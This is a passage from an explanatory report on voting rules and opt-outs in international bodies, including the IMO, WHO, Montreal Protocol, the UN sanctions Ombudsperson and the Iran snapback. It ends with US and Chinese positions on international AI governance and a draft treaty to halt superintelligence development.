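The committee instead approved a weaker text as the basis for more talks in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains the two main changes. Ships would start with a single emissions target, which would split into two at an unspecified date. Companies that missed the target could invest in shipping decarbonisation projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate complained that such money would go to profitable projects and reach small islands last.

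Under this plan, the rules would begin in 2029 at the earliest. The original framework is still formally available, but Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) considers its adoption in that form increasingly remote. Carbon Brief sees no guarantee that even the compromise would get enough votes. The United States still rejects any global levy and proposes a voluntary reward scheme, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) quotes him as refusing to be "held hostage" to oil producers.

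The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), a statement from an environmental research group, warns that countries may give up the agreement's ambition in pursuit of consensus. The agreement's supporters could have asked for a vote, since MARPOL does not require consensus, but they would have risked losing it, and even a victory might have led to American retaliation and left the largest economy outside the scheme. Tacit acceptance survived the dispute. BIMCO pointed out after the first delay that the committee never decided to abandon it, so there is no precedent for doing so.

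### Rejecting the health amendments

The World Health Organization (WHO) has an opt-out but no collective override. Its International Health Regulations set out what governments must do about outbreaks that could cross borders, such as reporting a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. An amendment adopted by the World Health Assembly, where all members sit, binds every party that does not reject it in time. Even if 100 governments rejected an amendment, it would still bind the rest.

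The Assembly adopted amendments by consensus in June 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic. The amendments added a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alert and required each government to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. Most parties had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. The United States did so on 18 July, and a few other countries, including Italy, also refused. The amendments entered into force for most of the others on 19 September 2025.

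The American government said the amendments threatened its sovereignty and used vague terms that could let the WHO influence domestic health policy, an objection it has also made to international bodies for AI. The amendments do not let the WHO order lockdowns or vaccination, and its emergency recommendations remain non-binding. But a government can reject an amendment for a poor reason or without giving one.

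As a result, different versions of the regulations now apply to different countries, and even the deadlines for rejecting changes vary. A 2022 amendment cut the time for rejecting future changes from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected it, so they kept the 18-month limit and had until 2026 to decide about the 2024 amendments.

These gaps are inconvenient, but the reversion point for a government that rejects an amendment is normally the previous regulations, which include the duty to report outbreaks. The other countries can still use the new alert level and name their authorities. A right to opt out of the reporting duty itself would be far more harmful, because a virus that spread unnoticed in one country could reach all the others.

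The regulations treat partial exemptions more strictly than outright rejections. If a government accepts an amendment with a reservation and at least a third of the other parties object, the Assembly can refuse the reservation by majority vote as incompatible with the regulations' purpose. The amendment then applies to that government only if it withdraws the reservation.

### No opt-out from ozone limits

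The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gives governments less freedom to refuse changes. It limits the production and use of chemicals such as CFCs, once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members can tighten those limits through "adjustments", which bind all of them six months after the official notice, and none has the right to object or opt out.

Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus. The original treaty would have halved the use of CFCs. An adjustment in 1990 required developed countries to end that use by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

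An adjustment needs an ordinary vote in favour, so a government that opposes one has a fair chance of stopping it before it is adopted. After that, the government can only comply or give a year's notice and leave the Protocol. Leaving is expensive because members restrict trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in some products containing them.

Adjustments can change only the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Each government therefore chooses whether to accept controls on a group of chemicals, but once it accepts them, the others can make those controls stricter without its further consent.

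Governments had good reason to rule out individual exemptions. A country that kept making CFCs could have sold them cheaply and attracted the factories that used them, while the damage to the ozone layer affected everyone. The rule does not prevent secret breaches, however. In 2019, scientists traced at least 40% of a recent rise in emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 to eastern China. But China had no exemption to cite, so the argument was about enforcement, and the Chinese government promised to act against illegal producers.

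### When does one state's exit defeat the purpose?

The five systems protect governments in different ways.

| Rule | Who can stop it for everyone after adoption | Can one state exempt itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation annexes | 97 of 193 states | Yes, except over the high seas |
| SOLAS amendments | More than a third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | Yes, but others need not recognise its certificates on that point |
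| MARPOL amendments (tacit acceptance) | A third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | Yes, but other countries can apply the rule to its ships in their ports |
| Health amendments | Nobody | Yes |
| Montreal adjustments | Nobody | No, unless it leaves the treaty |

An opt-out does little harm to a standard such as the one for runway lights, as long as pilots know where the exceptions are. Much of the harm often falls on the country that opts out, because foreign airlines avoid its airports or foreign ports turn away its ships. A collective override adds little in such cases.

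A limit on something dangerous or profitable is different, because each country mainly wants the others to obey it. In 1995, for example, a regional fisheries organisation set a total catch of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut off Canada and gave the EU 3,400 tonnes of it. The EU used its right to object and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If everyone else had caught their full share, the total would have been about 42,000 tonnes, more than 50% over the limit. Canada responded by seizing a Spanish trawler in international waters.

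An opt-out is even less useful when the governments are military rivals. If states could exempt themselves from chemical weapons inspections, the ones hiding weapons would be the first to do it. If a country opted out of a limit on computing power for AI training, it could build the system its rivals had agreed not to build, and they would then have little reason to keep to the limit. A collective override is safer because a rule that survives the vote still applies to the state that most wants to escape it.

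The usual argument for opt-outs is that a state without one may leave altogether, which would be worse. Whaling offers some support. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to ban commercial whaling. Norway objected, so the ban does not bind it, and it remains a member and reports its catches. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It continued to hunt under an exception for scientific research, and in 2019 it left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

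The evidence from other regimes that opt-outs attract and keep members is mixed. Aviation's opt-out may help explain why nearly every country belongs to ICAO, but the Montreal Protocol has just as many members and does not let them opt out of adjustments. It has other ways of keeping them, including trade restrictions and a fund that helps developing countries pay for substitutes. The United States rejected the health amendments but still left the WHO in January 2026.

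Whether an opt-out is enough also depends on how much damage a state can do while it remains a member. Norway catches several hundred minke whales a year from a population of more than 100,000, so the other members can tolerate its objection. They still get its data and might one day persuade it to stop. Members of a treaty banning nerve gas would gain much less from keeping a state that had exempted itself from the ban.

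## Can one official's recommendation bind a Security Council committee?

The UN Charter requires all UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including sanctions. But on one sanctions list, a single official from outside the Council can get a name removed even if most Council members want to keep it.

The list covers people and organisations that the Council links to Al-Qaida or Islamic State (ISIL). Every country must freeze the assets of those listed, refuse them entry and keep weapons from them. A committee with the same fifteen members as the Council runs the list and adds names by positive consensus.

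The Ombudsperson examines petitions from people who want to be removed from the committee's sanctions list. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the case, unless all fifteen members agree to keep the person on it. This is negative consensus, as in WTO disputes, except that any committee member can have the question referred to the Security Council.

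### The Kadi judgments

The sanctions began with Resolution 1267 of 1999, and the committee added many names after the attacks of September 2001. At first, a listed person could not petition the committee. A government had to request removal on the person's behalf, and any committee member could block it.

The committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets. He sued in the EU's courts. In September 2008, the Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had neither told him the evidence against him nor let him answer it. The Court reviewed only the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's decision. Even so, European governments now had to choose between obeying their courts and obeying the UN Charter.

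The Security Council responded in December 2009 with Resolution 1904, which created the Ombudsperson's office. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was the first Ombudsperson. She could gather information and set out the arguments, but could not recommend whether to remove a name, and the committee still needed consensus to remove one.

This did not satisfy the courts. *Falling Short* (Tzanakopoulos, 2013) identifies the UK Supreme Court's *Ahmed* judgment of January 2010 as the first by a national court that could take the new office into account. The judges welcomed the reform, but Lord Hope observed that there was still no effective judicial remedy. In September 2010, the EU's General Court annulled a second freeze on Kadi's assets and noted that removal from the list still required the committee's consensus.

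In June 2011, Resolution 1989 let the Ombudsperson recommend removing a name from the list. After such a recommendation, the committee needed consensus to keep the name on the list, whereas before it had needed consensus to remove it. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after he petitioned the Ombudsperson. The Court of Justice still ruled in his favour in July 2013, holding that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

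### One petition from start to finish

The current rules are in Resolution 2734 of June 2024, which the Council adopted by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024). They apply until June 2027.

The case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman on the list since 2003, shows how long each stage can take. His case began under the previous resolution, but the main stages are the same. The dates come from *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) by Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia who was then the Ombudsperson.

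| Stage | Time allowed | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Four months, plus up to two more | 28 December 2023 to 28 June 2024 |
| Dialogue and report | Two months, plus up to two more | Report sent to the committee on 28 October 2024 |
| Translation and reading | Depends on the translators | Ombudsperson presented the report on 23 December 2024 |
| Objection window | 60 days | Sanctions ended on 21 February 2025 |
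| Telling the petitioner | | Redacted report sent on 19 March 2025 |

In the first stage, the Ombudsperson requests information about the petitioner from governments, including committee members, the government that proposed the listing and the petitioner's home country. In the second stage, the Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, usually in person, and writes a report with a recommendation.

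The test is whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list today. Someone who once supported Al-Qaida but has since broken with it can therefore qualify for removal. Malanjum (2024) explains in *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* that a national court's conviction or acquittal does not settle the matter, because courts consider different questions and apply different standards of proof.

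The report goes to the committee in all six official UN languages. Since 2024, governments that supplied information also receive it and can attend the presentation, but they leave before the committee deliberates. The petitioner, who used to get only a summary, now gets the report with sensitive passages blacked out.

The default outcome follows the Ombudsperson's recommendation, whether that is to remove a name from the list or keep it. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list unless a committee member proposes removal and the committee agrees by consensus.

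### Has the committee ever overruled a recommendation?

By 28 March 2025, the office had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. By granting the 72, it removed 67 people, 28 organisations and one duplicate entry from the list. Of the other seven petitions, four became unnecessary when the committee removed the names early, one was withdrawn, and two were pending.

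The list has continued to shrink since then. The committee removed seven names in May 2026, including those of some men reported dead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026) records three more removals on 24 October. But the committee can also remove names without a petition, so these ten removals can't simply be added to the 72.

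No committee is known to have overruled a recommendation to remove a name, and no member is known to have referred one to the Council. *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, by the legal scholar Andrej Lang, finds that neither the committee nor the Council had ever overridden such a recommendation. Lang interviewed every Ombudsperson who had served by then, as well as diplomats who had sat on the committee.

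The dates suggest that committee members often let the deadline pass instead of agreeing to a removal. Dumont's name came off exactly 60 days after the presentation. In 2024, Yassine Chekkouri's came off after 63 days. Members could have agreed to remove either man sooner. By contrast, in three recent cases where the petitioner lost, the committee recorded the result on the day of the presentation. A government that dislikes a removal can avoid endorsing it by staying silent, much as EU governments do when they abstain in votes on weedkillers.

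As with the EU's committees, the absence of overrides does not show that the Ombudsperson ignores what governments want. The success rate of petitions has fallen from 77% by February 2018, with 57 granted and 17 refused (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018), to 15 of the next 31. The weakest listings may have been removed first, since many were made hurriedly in the months after September 2001. Later Ombudspersons may also have become more cautious. Outsiders can't check either explanation, because the reports are confidential even when the petitioner wins.

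### What would happen if a member referred a case?

The Security Council has the same fifteen members as the committee, but it votes differently. A decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it.

Suppose the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the United States wants to keep it and the other fourteen members want it removed. The United States loses in the committee, because keeping the name would require all fifteen members to agree. It then asks the chair to refer the question to the Council. The rules allow the Council 60 days to consider it, and the sanctions stay in force while it does so. Somebody proposes a resolution to remove the name, and the United States vetoes it.

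It is less clear what happens if a resolution is vetoed, and nobody has had to settle the question. The rules keep the sanctions in place until the Council decides, and a vetoed resolution is not obviously a decision. On the more natural reading, the name stays on the list, so a permanent member that fails to keep it there through the committee can do so with its veto in the Council. The petitioner's lawyer could argue that the sanctions continue only for the 60 days, after which the recommendation takes effect.

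The wording of the resolution would matter too. If it proposed to keep the name, the United States would need nine votes, and any permanent member that favoured removal could veto it. The Council used this kind of drafting to reverse the veto in its sanctions on Iran.

An elected member gains much less from a referral, because it has no veto. To defeat a resolution removing the name, it would need six other members to withhold their votes.

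The referral route probably made Resolution 1989 easier for the permanent members to accept, since they gave up a veto in the committee but kept one in the Council. The United States had no such fallback at the WTO. But the referral route probably doesn't fully explain why the permanent members accepted the resolution, for two reasons.

First, the courts had given governments a reason to compromise. If European courts kept annulling freezes, listed people could have moved money through European banks, making the sanctions less useful to the United States as well. Second, a government can keep its own sanctions on someone the UN has removed from its list. The United States kept Kadi on its national list until November 2014, two years after the UN removed him, so losing a case did it less harm than losing a trade dispute.

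Using the veto would also be awkward. The committee works in private, but the Council votes in public, so a permanent member would have to openly defend sanctions on a named person after an independent official had found no good basis for them. It might have to do so without being able to reveal its evidence. A veto would also give European judges a good reason to disregard the UN procedure. Governments may therefore value the veto more as reassurance than as a power they would use.

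### What the office depends on

The reversed vote covers only this list. On the day the Council adopted Resolution 1989, it moved the Taliban's names to a separate list, so the Taliban lost access to the Ombudsperson. The United Nations' *Procedures for delisting* explains that people on the UN's other lists can apply to an official called the Focal Point, whose role the Council expanded in July 2024. But the committees in charge of those lists still have to agree before a name comes off.

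The Ombudsperson also relies on governments for evidence and cannot compel them to provide it. In the two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven governments did not reply. The office has 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, and one more that covers a single case.

If a government that wants to keep a name on the list withholds evidence, the Ombudsperson may find no basis for the listing. Evidence that a government shares with the Ombudsperson but does not allow the petitioner to see can harm the petitioner, who cannot answer an allegation without knowing what it is. Governments also have less reason to hand over material that helps the petitioner.

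Insecure funding is another weakness. The Ombudsperson works for the UN on a consultant's contract that depends on budget approval, and Malanjum reports that the UN could no longer guarantee funding for longer periods. During one case, the UN had no money for his travel, so he had to cancel an interview with the petitioner. The committee agreed to a two-month extension, and he made the trip when funds became available.

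In March 2025, Malanjum gave nearly seven months' notice that he would leave on 1 October, so that the UN would have time to find a successor. An earlier vacancy had lasted almost a year, after Catherine Marchi-Uhel, the second Ombudsperson, left in August 2017. During that time a legal officer wrote the update to the Council. The office has no deputy, so nobody can make a recommendation during a vacancy, and without a recommendation the reversed vote cannot remove anyone from the sanctions list.

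The UN Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson in close consultation with the committee, so one hostile government cannot formally block an appointment the way the United States did at the WTO. A slow recruitment process or an unfunded contract could still leave the post empty.

Few people use the procedure. The office received no new petitions between March and September 2024 and accepted one in the following six months. Malanjum thinks many listed people, particularly in South-East Asia, do not know that they can apply.

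### Is this judicial review?

Prost has defended the office as a "realistic and workable" alternative to a court. She accepts that judicial review might be better in a perfect world, but thinks governments would never have agreed to it for Security Council decisions. Devika Hovell, an international lawyer, goes further and argues that an ombudsperson suits the Council's political setting better than a court would.

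Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, assessed the office after the vote was reversed and wanted a structurally independent body whose decisions the committee accepted as final (Emmerson 2012). Gavin Sullivan, a legal scholar, calls the office a fig leaf that helped restore the reputation of a system he considers incompatible with the rule of law. Lang considers both camps too sweeping. He thinks the office lacks features that a court needs but works surprisingly well in practice.

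The objection about finality is somewhat weaker now, since governments have apparently never overruled a recommendation in more than a decade. The objection about independence looks stronger than it did in 2012. Malanjum acknowledged that the UN Secretariat increasingly let him manage his own staff, but wrote that its measures "do not truly resolve the underlying structural problems". His contract depended on the next budget, and few people would call a judge independent under that condition.

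The Ombudsperson also does not review the original decision to list someone. Malanjum considers only the information available at the time of the petition and makes no assumptions about what the committee knew when it added the name. A person who should never have been listed can therefore get off the list, but will not receive a finding that the committee was wrong.

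## Will great powers accept a rule that removes their veto?

The permanent members of the Security Council gave up their veto over removals from one sanctions list, but they kept the option of taking a case to the Council and vetoing it there. Powerful states usually want some protection like this before they let others outvote them. *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, by the law professors Posner and Sykes, treats the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between efficient decisions and the protection of members' interests. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, they explain that a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, because more states have to agree, but reduces what they call exploitation costs, because the majority can outvote fewer states.

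In a council of fifteen, a simple majority lets eight governments overrule seven. If a decision needs twelve votes, at most three governments can be overruled, but supporters have to win over four more governments, each of which can ask for something in return. If a decision stands unless twelve governments reject it, supporters need to do hardly any bargaining, but eleven governments can vote against it and still have to obey.

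In 1945, the large states told the others that there would be no United Nations without a veto. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has slightly more than 16%, so it can block them alone.

Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, and blame this more on the difficulty of designing a good one than on the selfishness of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the price is the square of the number bought. One vote costs one unit and ten votes cost a hundred, so a state could afford to stop the decision it opposes most, but not every decision it dislikes. They concede the idea may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon. It would also favour rich members if votes were bought with money.

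### Two arguments about joining

It is not obvious that a great power would accept a reversed vote without a veto or something like it. The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. An agency that lasts long enough will eventually rule against each of its largest members on something that matters to them.
2. Under a reversed vote, a great power cannot stop the ruling alone and cannot count on finding enough allies.
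3. Outside the agency, it can still protect itself with its own intelligence services, sanctions and weapons.
4. Joining therefore exposes it to a serious loss and gives it little that it could not get by itself, so it will stay out.

The optimistic argument starts from what a great power wants from others:

1. A great power wants to restrain its rivals, and doing so alone is expensive and sometimes dangerous.
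2. The rivals will not accept a rule that exempts it.
3. It expects to break the rule less often than they do, or to have more friends on the council, so most rulings will go against somebody else.
4. The rulings it loses will cost it less than its rivals' restraint is worth, so it will join.

In 1994, the United States gave up its veto over trade rulings, and other countries lost theirs too. This fits the optimistic argument that great powers will accept a rule that removes their veto.

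The optimistic argument is weaker when two rivals both have to join, because they can't both be right that the rule will bind the other more often. Both might still join if one is overconfident or if the rule mostly affects third countries. Otherwise, each has to value its rival's restraint more than its own freedom, even if the rule binds both equally. Many arms control treaties depend on this, but it is harder for a government to accept than a rule it expects to bind its rival more often.

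### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the most dangerous plants, and inspect the rest. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

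Like a reversed vote, this would have stopped the Soviet Union from blocking a decision against itself, but a majority would still have had to vote for the punishment.

The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Security Council would handle violations with the veto intact.

According to Time's *Atomic Age*, Baruch's allies Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility, and by December 1946 only Australia and Brazil still supported his demand for an immediate decision. Baruch accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the report back to a working committee. The committee was to respect the American principles but adapt the wording to a General Assembly resolution on disarmament, which mentioned neither punishment nor vetoes. The Commission approved this by ten votes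 to none, with Poland abstaining. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said he was not taking part.

The ban on vetoes survived the redrafting because Baruch insisted on it, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. On 30 December, the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian delegation to the United Nations' *Cablegram UN1072* (1946) summarises Gromyko's three main objections:

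- The report did not clearly place the control system under the Security Council.
- Its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the UN Charter.
- A ban on atomic weapons should come first.

His point about the Charter had some force. The Charter gives the permanent members their veto, and amending it requires the consent of all five. Supporters of the plan could answer that governments were free to promise in a separate treaty not to use the veto on this subject, much as euro governments later promised how they would vote on deficits. But the plan would still have needed the Soviet Union to make that promise.

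The Commission's report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto and used it in June 1948 to block a resolution approving the plan. The General Assembly endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6 that November, but the vote had no practical effect. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet government clearly did not expect the rule to bind its rivals more often than itself. Most UN members at the time were friendly to the United States. Andrei Vyshinsky, a senior Soviet diplomat, complained that the authority would be an international trust under American control, because the Americans could always count on a majority. The plan would also have let inspectors into the Soviet Union while the United States still had its atomic bombs.

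But keeping the veto might not have produced an agreement. The introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb. On the American side, Dean Acheson, whose committee had produced the plan that Baruch started from, thought the provisions on punishment were a mistake. In his view, they added little, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule, and they were likely to drive the Soviet Union away.

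That December, Molotov had also conceded to the General Assembly's political committee that the veto would not let a permanent member obstruct the inspectors' everyday work. He may not have meant it, and this was never tested. Still, the concession suggests that the Soviet Union cared less about controlling each inspection than about controlling its consequences.

### The veto turned round on Iran

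Russia and China accepted a reversed vote in 2015, as parties to the deal in which Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. The Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated.

Security Council Resolution 2231 avoided this by changing what the Council would vote on. If one of the governments in the deal reported a serious breach by Iran, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions came back, which diplomats call "snapback".

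Keeping the sanctions lifted required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Britain, for example, could report a breach, veto the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and so restore them even if the other fourteen members disagreed. Russia and China could not block this, because their vetoes could only end the relief they wanted to keep.

They had good reasons to accept the rule. It applied to Iran and not to them, was due to expire after ten years, and gave some protection to contracts that companies signed before sanctions returned. Without it, the Western governments would probably not have agreed to lift the sanctions.

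On 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the rule was due to expire, Britain, France and Germany reported a breach. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Mishra (2025) reported for the UN's news service that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it in the vote on 19 September. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. If the Council had instead voted on restoring the sanctions, the same opinions would have kept them lifted.

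| Resolution | What it needs | Position of the fifteen members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | Nine in favour, but Russia and China can veto | Sanctions stay lifted |
| Keep the sanctions lifted | Nine votes and no veto | Four in favour | Sanctions return |

Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which the Council rejected on 26 September with the same split (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time the next day (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025).

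Russia and China refused to recognise the result. In a joint letter with Iran on 18 October, the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire, they argued that the three European governments had not followed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments under it. On this view, the report of a breach had no legal effect, the 30 days never began, and the resolution expired on schedule.

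The United States had lost a similar argument. It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it tried to restore UN sanctions, arguing that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, including Britain and France. The Council's president took no action, and hardly any other government treated the sanctions as restored. The next American administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

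The Russian and Chinese case seems weaker than the case against the United States in 2020, because the three European governments had never left the deal and the resolution lets a participant act on what it "believes" to be a serious breach. Russia and China also asked the Council to delay the return of sanctions, which fits awkwardly with their claim that nobody had validly triggered it. But lawyers often argue a second position in case the first one fails.

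Neither Russia nor China seems to have changed its mind by late 2026. The EU and Britain restored their own measures within days of the deadline, so snapback had a real effect on Iran. But the sanctions also restrict sales of heavy weapons, and the most likely sellers are Russia and China. The Council's sanctions committees work by positive consensus, so they can also hold up much of the compliance monitoring. The reversed vote took away their power to block the sanctions' legal return, but the Council still depends on them to carry the sanctions out.

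### Refusing, disabling and denying

A great power that dislikes a binding rule can refuse to join, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. It can also remain a member and disable the institution or, as Russia and China did, deny that anyone validly triggered the rule.

The United States has refused to join the Seabed Authority and, in a milder refusal, rejected the amended health regulations. It disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments. In shipping, it helped delay the Net-Zero Framework before tacit acceptance could begin, which blocked that one measure in much the same way. Russia ended the joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria by vetoing its renewal. The United States also denied that a late Appellate Body report keeps its automatic effect, although it didn't need that argument once the Appellate Body had stopped working.

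A state can disable an institution only if the institution still needs its consent for something, such as an appointment, a budget or the renewal of a mandate. To deny the rule, a state needs an argument about who may trigger it or whether they followed the procedure, and most treaties leave room for one. Denial is less damaging to the state than leaving, and less damaging to everybody else because governments that accept the result can still act on it. It works best when the state is one of those that have to enforce the rule.

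France has not needed any of these over its deficits, because the Commission never proposed a fine.

Great powers have refused such rules less often than the pessimistic argument implies. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the WTO, and all three ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its reversed vote on challenge inspections. None of the three is currently a party to the test-ban treaty, under which inspections need a vote in favour. If the voting rule were the main obstacle, they should have been readier to join the test-ban treaty than the chemical weapons one. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons matter more to these governments than chemical ones, but it suggests that they care more about a treaty's subject than about its voting rule.

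The optimistic argument explains why great powers join better than it explains what they do afterwards. The United States expected to gain from binding trade rulings, and Russia and China expected to gain from the Iran deal. All three resisted when the rule produced a result they disliked. Other members therefore cannot be sure that a government that signed because it expected to win will accept the rule when it loses.

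### American and Chinese positions on AI

The United States has opposed even an AI body that cannot bind anyone. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts to assess the evidence on AI. The panel makes no rules and has no inspectors. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. The United States had no veto in the Assembly, so the panel went ahead, and it published its preliminary findings in July in the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026).

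In November, at a summit of Pacific governments in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. He also said the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". His remarks leave room for talks with another government, but not obviously for an agency that issues orders.

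China is much friendlier to international bodies. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In November, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, another spokesperson objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

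China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, none was a G7 or EU country. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* puts the later number of signatories at 38. It lists WAICO's tasks as helping countries exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and training projects, and use AI in industry and medicine, none of which involves inspecting a member or ruling against one.

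In the test-ban talks, China held out for a higher threshold for inspections. Its support for international governance therefore does not show that it would accept findings it could not block.

The two governments have made more progress with each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, to meet by November. China's account also mentions the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China said of the name only that it respects the American wording.

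US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides set the next round for 27 November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement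 from the talks contains this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, TechRadar).

The incident channel would require less of either government than an agency would, because each would decide for itself what to report. Even so, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Since then, the US Commerce Department has restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China has threatened countermeasures.

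McGuire also observed that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, neither has much reason to expect a limit on training to bind mainly the other, since the United States could lose its lead and China could lose its chance to close the gap. They could still agree to a limit if each feared the other's next system more than it wanted its own, but neither has publicly said anything like that.

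Great powers may find it easier to agree on rules aimed at third parties. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Each government could expect to enforce a rule against such groups more often than it would have to answer for breaking it. Russia and China were in a similar position in 2015, when they accepted a reversed vote on Iran. Their later refusal to recognise the result shows that such an agreement might not last once one of the powers wants to protect the third party.

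## What do drafts for an international AI agency provide?

Researchers have drafted several treaty limits on AI training, though neither the United States nor China has proposed one. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. In that draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the two countries lead a coalition to halt AI development before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

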